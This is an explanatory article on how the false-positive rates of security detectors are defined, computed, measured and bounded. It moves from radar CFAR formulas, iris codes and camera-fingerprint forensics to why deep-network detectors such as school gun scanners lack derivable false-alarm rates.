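# False-positive rates of deep-learning detectors, and what they mean for security uses

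## What is a false-positive rate, and what does it mean to know one?

A detector takes an input, such as a radar echo, a photograph, a computer file or a passage of text, and either raises an alarm or does not. Its false-positive rate, also called the false-alarm rate, is the probability that it raises an alarm when the thing it looks for is absent. Much security detection now uses deep neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Nearly everything a security detector examines is harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce many false alarms.

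People often confuse the false-positive rate with other numbers. In November 2026, four students in Maryland sued the maker of a school gun detector, among others, alleging that police had detained them at gunpoint over a bag of Doritos. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports two figures from the complaint. The software put the probability of a firearm at 90%, and more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. Neither figure is a false-positive rate, because the 90% is a score for one image and the 99% is a share of alerts. A false-positive rate is the share of gun-free images that set off an alert, so its denominator includes the vast number that don't.

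### Scores, thresholds and the null hypothesis

Most detectors work in two steps. They compute a single number from the input x, the score T(x), and they raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold γ. In a neural network the score usually comes from the last layer, often squeezed to lie between 0 and 1. Diskin, Beer and colleagues (2022), in *CFARnet*, set out the standard definitions for such a detector:

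- false-positive rate = probability that T(x) ≥ γ when the target is absent
- detection rate (or true-positive rate) = probability that T(x) ≥ γ when the target is present

The null hypothesis is the statement that the target is absent, together with the distribution of inputs in that case. The distribution is the hard part to define. Pictures without a gun include empty corridors, umbrellas, clarinets and hands in pockets, and the false-positive rate is undefined until someone specifies how often each appears.

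Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first against the second as the threshold varies, and researchers commonly use it to compare detectors. As Diskin and colleagues point out, the curve assumes that somebody has already tuned the threshold to hit each false-positive rate along it. It doesn't show an operator whether a fixed threshold will keep the same false-positive rate when conditions change. If a detector's score grows with the power of the background noise, its ROC curve may be excellent at any one noise level, yet a threshold that gives 1 false alarm in 1,000 on a quiet day will give more on a noisy one. Noise power here is a nuisance parameter, an unknown property of the input that is irrelevant to the decision but can change the score.

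The p-value of an input's score is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a score at least as high as the one observed. If the null distribution is right and scores vary continuously, a detector that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.001 or less has a false-positive rate of 0.001. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, warn against the common mistake of reading a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. For example, a p-value of 0.001 for a suspicious bag does not mean there is a 99.9% chance that the bag contains a weapon.

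A network's output expresses its degree of confidence in its own prediction. It is not a p-value, though both lie between 0 and 1, because it doesn't measure how often pure noise would score as high. Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Convolutional neural networks* about searches for gravitational waves, where a claim of discovery depends on its statistical significance. Measuring how often noise scores that high requires running the detector on noise. PyCBC, an established search program that does not use neural networks, shifts the recordings of two observatories against each other by more than the time light needs to travel between them. No real wave can then appear in both at once, so any candidate event that remains is a false alarm. The significance of a candidate in the unshifted recordings is calculated from the number of false alarms at least as loud.

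### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Vendors and researchers often describe a detector as "calibrated", a word with two unrelated uses. In machine learning, it normally means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). This property can be called *probability calibration*. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, also uses "calibrated" this way.

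Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. The networks of 2017 were overconfident, and temperature scaling, a correction with one adjustable parameter, closed most of the gap. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found newer image classifiers underconfident on familiar data. Temperature scaling cut the average gap for one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016, though on heavily corrupted images such corrections could make a model's calibration worse.

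In detection work, calibrating a detector means setting its threshold to produce a stated false-positive rate. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, argues for calibration on the grounds that a threshold is meaningful only together with the false-positive rate it produces.

Probability calibration concerns how many of the inputs with a given score contain the target, while the false-positive rate is the share of inputs without the target that score above the alarm threshold. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A checkpoint screens 1,000 bags, 100 of which contain a knife. Any score above 0.5 raises an alarm, and the operators want a false-positive rate of 1%. They can choose between two classifiers.

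| Classifier | Score | Bags with this score | With a knife | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| A | 0.05 | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| B | 0.91 | 100 | 91 | 9 |
| B | 0.01 | 900 | 9 | 891 |

Detectors A and B both have perfect probability calibration. Knives are in 55% of the bags that A scores at 0.55 and 91% of those that B scores at 0.91, and the low scores are equally accurate. But A raises false alarms on 45 of the 900 harmless bags (5%), while B raises them on 9 (1%). Moving A's threshold does not fix this, because no bag triggers an alarm if the threshold is above 0.55, and every bag does if it is 0.05 or lower.

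*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives the general relation between false positives and misses. It measures false positives by a classifier's average score on inputs without the target, and misses by the average shortfall from 1 on inputs with the target. If the classifier's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and the target's share of the inputs is μ, the average shortfall equals (1 − μ)/μ times the average score. At the checkpoint that factor is 9, so A's average score of 0.075 corresponds to a shortfall of 0.675, and B's 0.019 to 0.171. For a given μ, calibration therefore fixes the ratio of the two averages but not their size. A classifier that gives every bag the score 0.1, the overall share of bags with knives, is also perfectly calibrated but is useless for telling which bags contain them.

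The reverse is also possible. If we square all of B's scores and its threshold, the same bags trigger alarms, so the false-positive rate is still 1%, but the confidences no longer match how often B is right.

### Computed, measured, bounded or unknown

The strongest basis for a false-positive rate, in theory, is a formula. Radar engineers can derive the rate from a model of the noise before they collect any data, and the same can be done wherever the null hypothesis has a simple mathematical form. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) works through an example from finance. Its detector scanned S&P 500 futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements, and flagged a two-minute window if the price moved by more than ten times its one-second standard deviation. A price that follows a random walk takes 120 one-second steps in two minutes, and its typical movement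 grows with the square root of that number, to about 11 one-second standard deviations. The threshold is therefore less than one standard deviation of the two-minute move, and the computed false-positive rate is 36%. A threshold of three standard deviations of the two-minute move would have given a rate of 0.27%. Computing these rates requires no sample, but their accuracy depends on the random-walk model.

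Researchers measure a false-positive rate by running the detector on samples that don't contain the target and counting the alarms. *IdeaLens* ran its detector on 80,000 documents by human writers, 10,000 in each of eight formats, and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded. A collection like this, held out from training and used to set the threshold, is called a calibration set. *IdeaLens* set no threshold that rested on fewer than 25 expected false positives, which ruled out target rates below about 0.03% for the whole collection and 0.25% for a single format. It also measured the rate again on every later test, because a threshold set on one kind of human writing might give a different rate on another.

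Estimating a false-positive rate by counting false positives in a sample leaves sampling error, even when nothing about the inputs changes. *FARE* (2026), on a method for catching providers who swap one image generator for another, calculates that with 10,000 calibration samples and a threshold set for a nominal rate of 0.1%, the true rate lies between 0.048% and 0.171% for 95% of possible calibration sets.

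A bounded rate deals with this by giving a ceiling in place of an estimate. In the *FARE* calculation the ceiling is 0.157%, with 95% confidence. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, built a general framework for guarantees of this kind, which work with any model and without knowledge of the distribution that the data come from. *ShiftGuard* (2026) shows what the procedure looks like in practice for an image classifier that may decline to answer:

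1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration label.
2. For each threshold, count the predictions it lets through (m) and the errors among them (k).
3. From k and m, compute an upper limit on the true error rate, the Clopper-Pearson bound, made strict enough to hold for all the candidates at once.
4. Keep the thresholds whose limit meets the target. If there are none, report "not certified."

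This is the error rate among accepted predictions, but the same arithmetic applies to false alarms among target-free samples. The guarantee has a 5% chance of failing because of an unlucky calibration sample, and it assumes that later inputs come from the same population as the calibration set. Such bounds are attractive for deep learning because they require no assumptions about the network's inner workings.

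Often the rate is unknown. ZeroEyes, whose gun-detection software runs on cameras in 43 US states, has released little public data on its false positives, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes a similar lack of hard data across school weapon detection.

### Per image, per comparison, per hour

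A rate of one in a million is reassuring or alarming depending on what there are a million of. Face recognition has a separate name for each unit. The false match rate (FMR) applies to one comparison between two faces. The false-positive identification rate (FPIR) applies to one search of a face against a database of N people. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards institute, links them for systems that run a search as N separate comparisons:

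FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a false match rate of one in a million, a search against 1,000 people gives a false positive about 0.1% of the time. This rises to 9.5% against 100,000 people and 63% against a million. These figures assume that a search makes a separate comparison with each person, but NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work this way. Some of them adjust their scores so that the size of the database does not affect the false positive rate. For algorithms that do not make separate comparisons, the rate can be measured only by testing whole searches.

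Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives false-positive figures for one hypothetical system per attribute, per person and per city. The system tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and payments made. Each attribute has a 0.5% probability of matching a suspicious pattern by chance, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. An innocent person has five chance matches on average and a 0.0226% probability of reaching 15, so a city of a million innocent people would produce about 226 false alerts.

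In video, false alarms accumulate over time because the software examines many frames. If software examined one frame per second from each of 9,500 cameras, the number The Banner gives for the Maryland school district, a false-positive rate of one in a million per frame would produce one false alarm per camera every 278 hours, or nearly twelve days. Across the district, that would be about 820 false alarms a day.

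Even that conversion is rough, because neighboring frames resemble each other and one oddly held umbrella can trigger false alarms in dozens of frames in a row. Gebhard and colleagues describe the same problem with networks that slide a window along a recording. If the overlapping windows around one event give alarm, alarm, nothing, alarm, alarm, nothing, alarm, it is unclear how many detections to count, so a rate per window doesn't convert neatly into a rate per hour.

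### From the rate to the share of correct alarms

A guard who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. That quantity is the precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on the base rate π, the share of inputs in which the target is really present:

precision = (π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

If one input in a million is a target, a billion inputs contain 1,000 targets, and a detector that catches 99% of them finds 990. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the other 999,999,000 inputs produce about a million false alarms, so the precision (the share of alarms that are real) is 990 in 1,000,989, or roughly 0.1%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000,000, there are about 1,000 false alarms and the precision is just under 50%. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall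 to about 1 in 9 million. Raising the detection rate hardly helps, since catching all 1,000 targets would still leave the first detector's precision at about 0.1%.

Precision measured in one setting can therefore be badly misleading in another. Huang and colleagues could check this on real data by using official calendars to see which of their flagged price jumps coincided with an announcement. They ran the same detector on three sets of dates. Precision was 100% where every date had an announcement, 91% where 82% did, and 18% where about 10% did. Someone who averaged the two good results would have expected 95.5% on the last set, while the formula above gives 17.7%. The test covered one detector in one market, but the arithmetic applies generally. The 100% precision revealed nothing about the detector's false-positive rate, which was 36%, because a false alarm was impossible when every date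 had an announcement.

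## How does a signal-processing detector get its rate from a formula?

The noise in a radar or radio receiver comes from the random motion of many electrons, and the sum of many small independent effects closely follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. An engineer can use that distribution to work out which score to compute and where to set the threshold.

### A known signal in noise of known power

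Suppose first that the engineer knows exactly both p₀(x), the probability density of an input x without a target, and p₁(x), the density with one. The quotient p₁(x)/p₀(x) is the likelihood ratio. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, a detector that raises an alarm whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold has the highest detection rate of any detector with the same or a lower false-positive rate. The proof relies on the fact that adding an input to the set that triggers an alarm raises the false-positive rate in proportion to p₀(x) and the detection rate in proportion to p₁(x). The best set therefore starts with the inputs that have the highest ratio and grows until the false-positive rate reaches its limit.

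Take a receiver that records n readings. Without a target, each reading is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With a target, each also contains a positive constant A. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

log [p₁(x)/p₀(x)] = (A/σ²)(x₁ + … + xₙ) − nA²/(2σ²)

Only the sum of the readings depends on the data, so a threshold on the ratio amounts to a threshold on the sum. Without a target, the sum of n independent readings has mean 0 and standard deviation σ√n. Dividing by that standard deviation gives the score

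T = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / (σ√n)

which follows the standard bell curve. The false-positive rate is the area under the curve to the right of the threshold: 1 in 1,000 for a threshold of 3.09, and 1 in a million for 4.75. A target shifts the curve to the right by A√n/σ without changing its shape, so the detection rate comes from the same curve. With 100 readings and a signal half as large as σ, the shift is 5, and a detector with the threshold at 4.75 catches about 60% of targets.

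Real signals are rarely constant. If the engineer expects a pulse of a certain shape, the same algebra replaces the plain sum with a weighted one, in which each reading counts in proportion to the strength of the expected pulse at that moment. This weighted sum is the matched filter, the standard tool for finding a known waveform in noise. (Gravitational-wave searches use it too, but they measure their false-alarm rate, because their noise contains bursts that a Gaussian model does not predict.)

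### Dividing by the estimated noise power

The formula for T contains σ, so an error in σ changes the false-positive rate. If the true noise power σ² is twice the assumed value, a threshold set at 4.75 assumed standard deviations is only 3.36 true standard deviations from zero. The false-positive rate is then about 3.9 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million.

The usual remedy is the generalized likelihood ratio test. It fills in each unknown quantity with the value that makes the data most probable, separately for each hypothesis, and then takes the ratio. Diskin and colleagues use the same constant signal as their running example, with both A and σ unknown. Without a target, the best estimate of σ² is the mean square of the readings. With a target, the best estimate of A is the average reading, and that of σ² is the mean squared deviation from the average. After some algebra, the test comes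 down to a threshold on

T = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (x₁² + … + xₙ²)

Without a target, tripling the noise triples every reading, so the numerator and denominator both grow ninefold and T stays the same. The no-target distribution of T therefore does not depend on σ, and a single threshold gives the same false-positive rate at every noise level. This is called the constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) property. The denominator estimates nσ², so the receiver in effect measures its own noise and tests for the signal at the same time.

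In this example the property holds exactly for any number of readings. Diskin and colleagues note that, in general, the generalized test has this property only in the limit of many readings and under some technical conditions. They also warn that the test is sensitive to deviations from its theoretical model.

### Cell averaging in radar

A radar sorts echoes into cells by distance, and often by speed as well, and measures the power in each. Besides receiver noise, a cell may contain clutter (unwanted echoes from waves, rain or the ground). Clutter varies from place to place, so the radar estimates its strength from nearby cells. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (Weinberg, 2017) traces such schemes to the 1960s. The best known, cell-averaging CFAR, raises an alarm if the power in the tested cell exceeds the average of N neighboring cells multiplied by a factor *a*. The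 radar leaves a few guard cells on either side of the tested cell out of the average, in case a large target spills into them.

The false-positive rate takes only a few lines to derive:

1. If the noise is Gaussian, its power Z₀ in the tested cell follows an exponential distribution. The probability that Z₀ exceeds a level t is e^(−t/μ), where μ is the average power.
2. The threshold is (a/N)(Z₁ + … + Z_N), where Z₁ to Z_N are the powers in the neighbors. For given neighbors, the probability of a false alarm is therefore the product of N factors, e^(−aZ₁/(Nμ)) and so on.
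3. The neighbors are independent and follow the same distribution as the tested cell, so each factor averages 1/(1 + a/N).
4. Multiplying the averages gives P_FA = (1 + a/N)^(−N).

The average power μ cancels out, so the same multiplier a works whether the sea is calm or rough. For N = 16 and a target rate of one in a million, a is 16 × (10^(6/16) − 1), or about 21.9. The radar raises an alarm if a cell holds more than 21.9 times the average power of its 16 neighbors.

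Keeping the rate constant this way means missing some targets. An engineer who knew μ exactly could set the threshold at 13.8μ, since e^(−13.8) is about one in a million. For a fluctuating target whose echo is on average 100 times as strong as the noise, Weinberg's formulas give a detection rate of 87% with μ known and 81% with μ estimated from 16 cells. Using more neighbors would narrow the gap, and the simulated radar in *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array Using FMCW Radar* (2025) uses 56. But a wider window is more likely to include clutter of a different strength.

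The rate applies to one cell. *CFAR based NOMP for Line Spectral Estimation and Detection* (2022), a paper on finding tones in a frequency spectrum, multiplies this rate by the number of cells to get the average number of false alarms.

Radars with several antennas use a more general version. Their noise is correlated between antennas and between pulses, so the unknown is a matrix of correlations. Coluccia, Fascista and Ricci (2019), in *CFAR Feature Plane*, describe the solution that Kelly derived from the generalized likelihood ratio test. It estimates the matrix from target-free samples, and its score without a target does not depend on any unknown quantity. With one antenna and one pulse, it reduces to cell averaging. Kelly's detector tends to reject signals from unexpected directions, while a variant, the adaptive matched filter, tolerates them. Both have the CFAR property, so an engineer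 can choose either and still know the false-positive rate.

### Clutter edges and sea spikes

The derivation assumed that the tested cell and its neighbors have the same average noise power. At a coastline or the edge of a rain shower they may not. If the clutter in the tested cell is r times as strong as in its neighbors, the same steps give

P_FA = (1 + a/(rN))^(−N)

With N = 16, a = 21.9 and r = 2, the false-positive rate is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. A mere doubling of the clutter has raised the rate from 1 in a million to about 1 in 4,000. (Deliberate jamming can produce the same kind of mismatch.)

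Weinberg simulated a window of 32 neighbors sliding across such an edge, with a design rate of 1 in 10,000. False alarms first become rarer, because strong clutter enters the window and raises the threshold. They jump when the tested cell itself crosses the edge, because half of its neighbors are still in weak clutter. If the clutter is ten times as strong beyond the edge, the algebra gives a rate of about 6 × 10⁻¹³ just before the crossing and 6 × 10⁻³ just after it. Once the whole window has crossed, the rate returns to 1 in 10,000.

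Engineers have many variants for handling uneven surroundings, but each has a weakness. One averages the two sides of the window separately and uses the smaller average. This protects against a second target among the neighbors, which would otherwise raise the threshold and hide the first. But *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), a survey, describes it as susceptible to clutter edges. Using the larger average handles clutter edges better but makes it easier for a second target to hide the first. Another variant ranks the neighbors by power and uses, say, the second strongest instead of an average. In Weinberg's simulations, it lost fewer detections to a strong second target, but its false-positive rate at a clutter edge behaved much like that of cell averaging.

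A change in the shape of the noise distribution is harder to deal with than a change in its strength. The radars of the 1960s had coarse cells, and the exponential distribution fitted sea clutter well. In high-resolution radars, sea clutter has a much heavier tail because single waves produce spikes that look like small targets, such as periscopes. Weinberg reports that the older detectors could not keep a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) in such clutter.

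The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the tail of the power distribution, as the Pareto distribution, one of the models now in use, shows. Suppose the radar's estimate of the average power is exact and its threshold is 13.8 times that average, which gives a rate of one in a million under the assumed distribution. If the power actually follows a Pareto distribution with the same average and a shape parameter of 3, the probability of exceeding the threshold is (1 + 13.8/2)^(−3), or about 1 in 500. Restoring the rate to one in a million would require a threshold of 198 times the average power, which would hide many real targets.

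Weinberg describes detectors with the full CFAR property for heavy-tailed clutter that follows a Weibull, log-normal or simpler type of Pareto distribution. For the more realistic Pareto type in the example above, the known detectors keep a constant false-alarm rate when the shape parameter changes, but not when the scale parameter does.

### Iris codes

Such formulas also exist for some biometric systems. John Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, invented a way to turn an image of the iris into 2,048 bits, called the iris code. To compare two eyes, a computer calculates the share of bits that differ, called the Hamming distance. Two images of the same eye give a small distance, so the system declares a match if the distance is below a threshold. The null hypothesis is that the codes come from different eyes.

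Bits from different eyes agree or disagree like tosses of a fair coin, so the distance should follow a binomial distribution centered on 0.5. But neighboring bits in an iris code are correlated, so 2,048 bits carry less information than 2,048 independent tosses. The width of the distribution therefore has to come from data. If the measured distances have standard deviation s, the effective number of tosses is 0.25/s². Daugman estimated this number at about 249 in an earlier paper, *How Iris Recognition Works*.

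The method also needs two corrections. The head may be tilted, so the computer tries several rotations, usually seven, and keeps the closest match. Each extra try adds a chance of a false match, just as each extra person in a face database does, and the same formula accounts for it. The second correction is for a nuisance parameter, the number of bits the system can compare, which varies because eyelids and lashes hide part of the iris. A small distance is weaker evidence when it comes from fewer bits, so the system multiplies the distance's deviation from 0.5 by √(n/911), where n is the number of bits compared. For example, a raw distance of 0.30 over 400 bits becomes 0.37. Like the division by noise power, this keeps the null distribution the same from one input to the next.

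Daugman, in *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes* (2006), checked the binomial model on a border-control watch-list from the United Arab Emirates. He compared all 632,500 irises with one another, which gave 200 billion pairs, and the binomial curve fitted their distances closely. The smallest distance was about 0.26. He recommended a threshold of 0.22 for a national identity scheme in the United Kingdom, which would need about 10¹⁵ comparisons. No pair of different eyes had come that close, so he extrapolated the false-match rate at 0.22 from the binomial curve.

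The effective number of tosses depends on who is in the database. In *Ethnicity and Biometric Uniqueness*, Daugman, Downing and colleagues (2023) found 228 among students and staff at two Nigerian universities, whose irises have a coarser texture, and 260 in an American database with few Black participants. This small difference has a large effect in the tail of the distribution. At a threshold of 0.30 and without rotations, the binomial formula gives about 5 false matches in 100 billion comparisons for 260 tosses and ten times as many, about 5 in 10 billion, for 228. Lowering the threshold slightly makes up for this. In the paper's example, a threshold of 0.38 for the Nigerian group is equivalent to one of 0.39 for the American group.

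Their 1.4 million Nigerian comparisons were too few to test rates of one in a million directly. But they report that NIST ran 1.2 trillion comparisons across several populations, a larger test than most computed rates in security have had, and confirmed the predicted rates of one in a million at 0.33 and one in a billion at 0.30.

### Camera fingerprints

Police use another statistical test to link a photograph to the camera that took it. Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel on an image sensor slightly more or less sensitive to light than its neighbors. This pattern of differences, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), leaves a faint trace in every picture. An analyst estimates a camera's pattern by using a noise filter to remove the visible scene from a few dozen of its images, then combining what is left. The detector then measures how strongly the noise extracted from a questioned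 photograph correlates with that pattern.

Fridrich's *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic* starts from a generalized likelihood ratio test and simplifies it to a correlation. The usual score, the peak-to-correlation energy, is the squared correlation at the correct alignment divided by the average squared correlation at other alignments. This is again a signal divided by a local estimate of the noise. If the photograph's noise and the camera's pattern behave like unrelated Gaussian noise, the score at a fixed alignment is the square of a standard Gaussian variable and would exceed the common threshold of 60 about once in 100 trillion comparisons.

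Measured rates were never as low as the Gaussian figure. *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009) covered over a million images from 6,896 cameras. Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, reports that at a threshold of 60 the test had a false-positive rate of 2.4 in 100,000 and attributed 97.6% of images correctly. That false-positive rate is more than a billion times the Gaussian figure, but it was still low enough to be useful. According to Kirchner, the field adopted 60 because of this test, so in practice the threshold was based on a measurement of the cameras of the time.

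Later phones process their images much more heavily. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, collected over 33,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, taken with 45 smartphone and 25 camera models. They compared each camera's pattern with pictures that other users had taken with the same model. At the threshold of 60, the false-positive rates differed widely:

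| Phone | Resolution | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone XS Max | 12 MP | 0% |
| iPhone 11 Pro | 12 MP | 8.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 12 MP | 0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 | 12 MP | 18.1% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro | 40 MP | 0% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro | 20 MP | 27.4% |

For one Fujifilm model with a false-positive rate above 60%, serial numbers in the files confirmed that the pictures came from different cameras. On the iPhone 11 Pro, most false matches involved portrait mode, in which software processes the background. For the Samsung Galaxy S10e, Iuliani and colleagues found no explanation in the image content or the metadata. Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because pictures from the wrong camera often scored above the median for pictures from the right one. These errors matter because investigators use the technique in cases of child sexual exploitation and courts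 have accepted it as evidence.

In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones* (2026), Loison, Bammey and colleagues tested 30 newer phones and compared only phones with the same model and software version. To hold false positives to 5%, they needed thresholds between 213 and 2,652, depending on the group. On the iPhone 17 Pro Max with iOS 26.1, the threshold was 1,527, and only 11.2% of pictures matched their own phone.

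They traced the high scores to a component that all phones of a model share. They corrected for it much as a radar corrects for clutter, by subtracting from each score the average score of the same picture against the other phones in the group. The detection rate on that iPhone rose to 93.8%, still at 5% false positives, which suggests that the phone's individual pattern is still detectable once the shared one is removed. The method is not ready for casework. No group had more than six phones, the calculation assumes that the true source is among the candidates, and Loison and colleagues call a 5% rate too high for forensic use. There is also no formula for the corrected score's false-positive rate, so the threshold again has to be set from samples.

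The accuracy of a computed rate depends on the noise model behind it, but researchers can check the assumptions of an explicit model. Fridrich's chapter includes the assumption that failed, which is that two cameras of the same model have statistically independent fingerprints. Iuliani and colleagues could test it directly by comparing pictures from different phones of one model. Similarly, a radar engineer can record echoes from an empty sea and compare their distribution with the exponential curve.

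## Why can the same calculation not be done for a deep network?

*Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) compares a conventional radar detector with a neural network. The conventional detector sets its threshold by averaging 20 neighboring cells and multiplying the result by 8.25, the value the cell-averaging formula gives for a target false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The network produces a number between 0 and 1 for each cell, which the paper compares with "an arbitrary threshold". No formula links that threshold to a false-positive rate.

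Radar engineers can calculate the false-positive rate because they know the distribution of inputs without a target and can work out the distribution of scores from it. Someone whose network looks for guns in photographs lacks both that distribution and a way to get from it to the scores.

### The missing null model

The null hypothesis for a school gun detector covers every camera image without a gun, and nobody can write down the probability density of those images. By contrast, Gaussian radar noise has a single unknown, its average power. A color image of only 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, which gives about 10^29,592 possible images. Nearly all of them look like static, and no simple equation separates out the tiny fraction that a camera might take.

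Researchers can train a network to estimate the density. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, call learning probability models "notoriously difficult", but their model gives an estimated log probability for any image. But different models give very different estimates. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) lists results for several models on a standard collection of 64-by-64 photographs. Two that follow the same convention use an average of 3.31 and 3.20 bits for each number in a photograph. Each photograph has 12,288 numbers, so the difference is about 1,350 bits, and the second model gives a typical photograph a probability about 10^407 times as high as the first does.

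A density model gives the right false-positive rate if it assigns the right total probability to the images that trigger alarms, even if it is wrong about individual images. But for a rate of one in a million, that total has to be correct to within about one part in a million. If the model leaves out something that appears in 1 of every 10,000 real images, such as low sun glinting off a wet umbrella, and the detector classifies it as a gun, the true false-positive rate is at least 1 in 10,000, whatever the calculation gives. A density fitted to photographs in general may also describe images of one school's corridors poorly.

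One null hypothesis that is easy to state is that all possible images are equally likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, built a sampler that estimates how a network's scores are distributed over all these images. In one two-class task, both of the networks they tested gave very negative scores to most of the images that people could not recognize. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) presents a tool that estimates, with guaranteed accuracy, the share of inputs that have a given property. It works on binarized networks, a simplified type whose internal values take only two levels. Both methods do calculate a rate, but almost every image under this null hypothesis looks like static, and a low rate on static does not imply a low rate on real objects. A gun detector that raises a false alarm on one in a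 trillion static images could still raise one on every clarinet.

### From the input to the score

Now suppose the input distribution is known and is Gaussian noise. The first layer of a network computes weighted sums of the inputs, which are still Gaussian. A nonlinear step then usually replaces every negative number with zero. Half of the resulting values may be exactly zero, while the distribution of the other half keeps the shape of the positive side of a bell curve. The second layer adds up hundreds of these numbers, which are correlated because they all come from the same input. Their sum follows no standard distribution, and further layers repeat the process.

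Within a region of inputs where the same units are at zero, the network is a linear function. An exact calculation could therefore find, for each region, the probability that an input falls in it and scores above the threshold, then add up these probabilities. But a network with only 100 units could have up to 2^100 regions, or about 10^30, and image networks have far more units.

Approximations are possible in special cases. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call the exact calculation typically intractable. They follow the distribution through the network by means of a limited set of summary numbers:

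1. Start with the means, variances and covariances of the inputs, which describe a Gaussian distribution completely.
2. At each layer's weighted sums, update these numbers exactly.
3. At each nonlinear step, update them with a truncated series, and add higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution has moved from a Gaussian one.
4. Read off the estimate at the output.

The method was tested on the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold, which is the same kind of quantity as a false-positive rate. It used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. Its relative error was under 30% even for events with probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, which are a hundred times too rare for a sample of that size.

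This is encouraging for detectors but still far from applying to them. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and random weights, and the inputs were Gaussian. A gun detector is a trained network, and the distribution of its inputs is available only through examples. Wu and colleagues list both features as open problems.

### What training minimizes

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on a collection of examples, and a rare mistake contributes little to that average. A common measure of error on a harmless image is −ln(1 − score), which is large when the score is close to 1. Suppose a network wrongly gives one harmless image in a million a score of 0.99. The error on each such image is 4.6, which adds only 0.0000046 to the average. Lowering the score of every other harmless image from 0.02 to 0.01 would reduce the average by 0.01, about 2,200 times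 the amount the mistakes add. With a threshold of 0.5, however, those mistakes cause all the false alarms, so lowering the other scores would prevent none of them.

Many training sets would not contain that image. If only one harmless picture in a million is of that kind, a set with 100,000 harmless pictures has about a 10% chance of including one.

*Law-Invariant Operators for Stochastic Mechanics* (2026) reports a measurement of this effect outside detection. Its networks were trained to predict how a beam bends under random conditions, and were also used to estimate the probability of an unusually large deflection, whose true value was 1.095%. Raising the number of training examples from 500 to 9,000 cut the average error in the predicted shape from 1.201% to 0.320%, nearly a factor of four. The error in the estimated probability fell only from 0.321 to 0.204 percentage points, still almost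 a fifth of the true value. Security screening typically concerns events rarer than 1%.

### Fitting a curve to the scores

A shortcut would be to ignore the network's interior and run the network on a few thousand harmless inputs. If a histogram of the scores looked like a bell curve, one could then read the false-positive rate off the fitted curve.

Radar noise provides an example of how a fitted curve can give the wrong false-alarm rate. Suppose, as in cell averaging, that the noise power in each cell follows an exponential distribution, and that the score is the average over 100 cells. The score's distribution is then close to Gaussian. If the fitted Gaussian curve predicts 1 false alarm in 100 at some threshold, the true rate is about 1.4 in 100, an error many users could accept. If it predicts 1 in a million, the true rate is about 14 in a million. The fitted curve is the same in both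 cases, but the second threshold lies far out in the tail, where the slight skew of the true distribution matters much more.

Braca, Millefiori and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Based on Machine Learning*, describe the mathematics behind this gap for learned scores that combine many observations. The central limit theorem explains why the bulk of such scores looks Gaussian. A different theory, large deviations, describes how fast the probability of an error shrinks as observations accumulate. That speed depends on the whole distribution of the learned score. They add that the error rates seldom have a closed form, even when the distribution of the data does.

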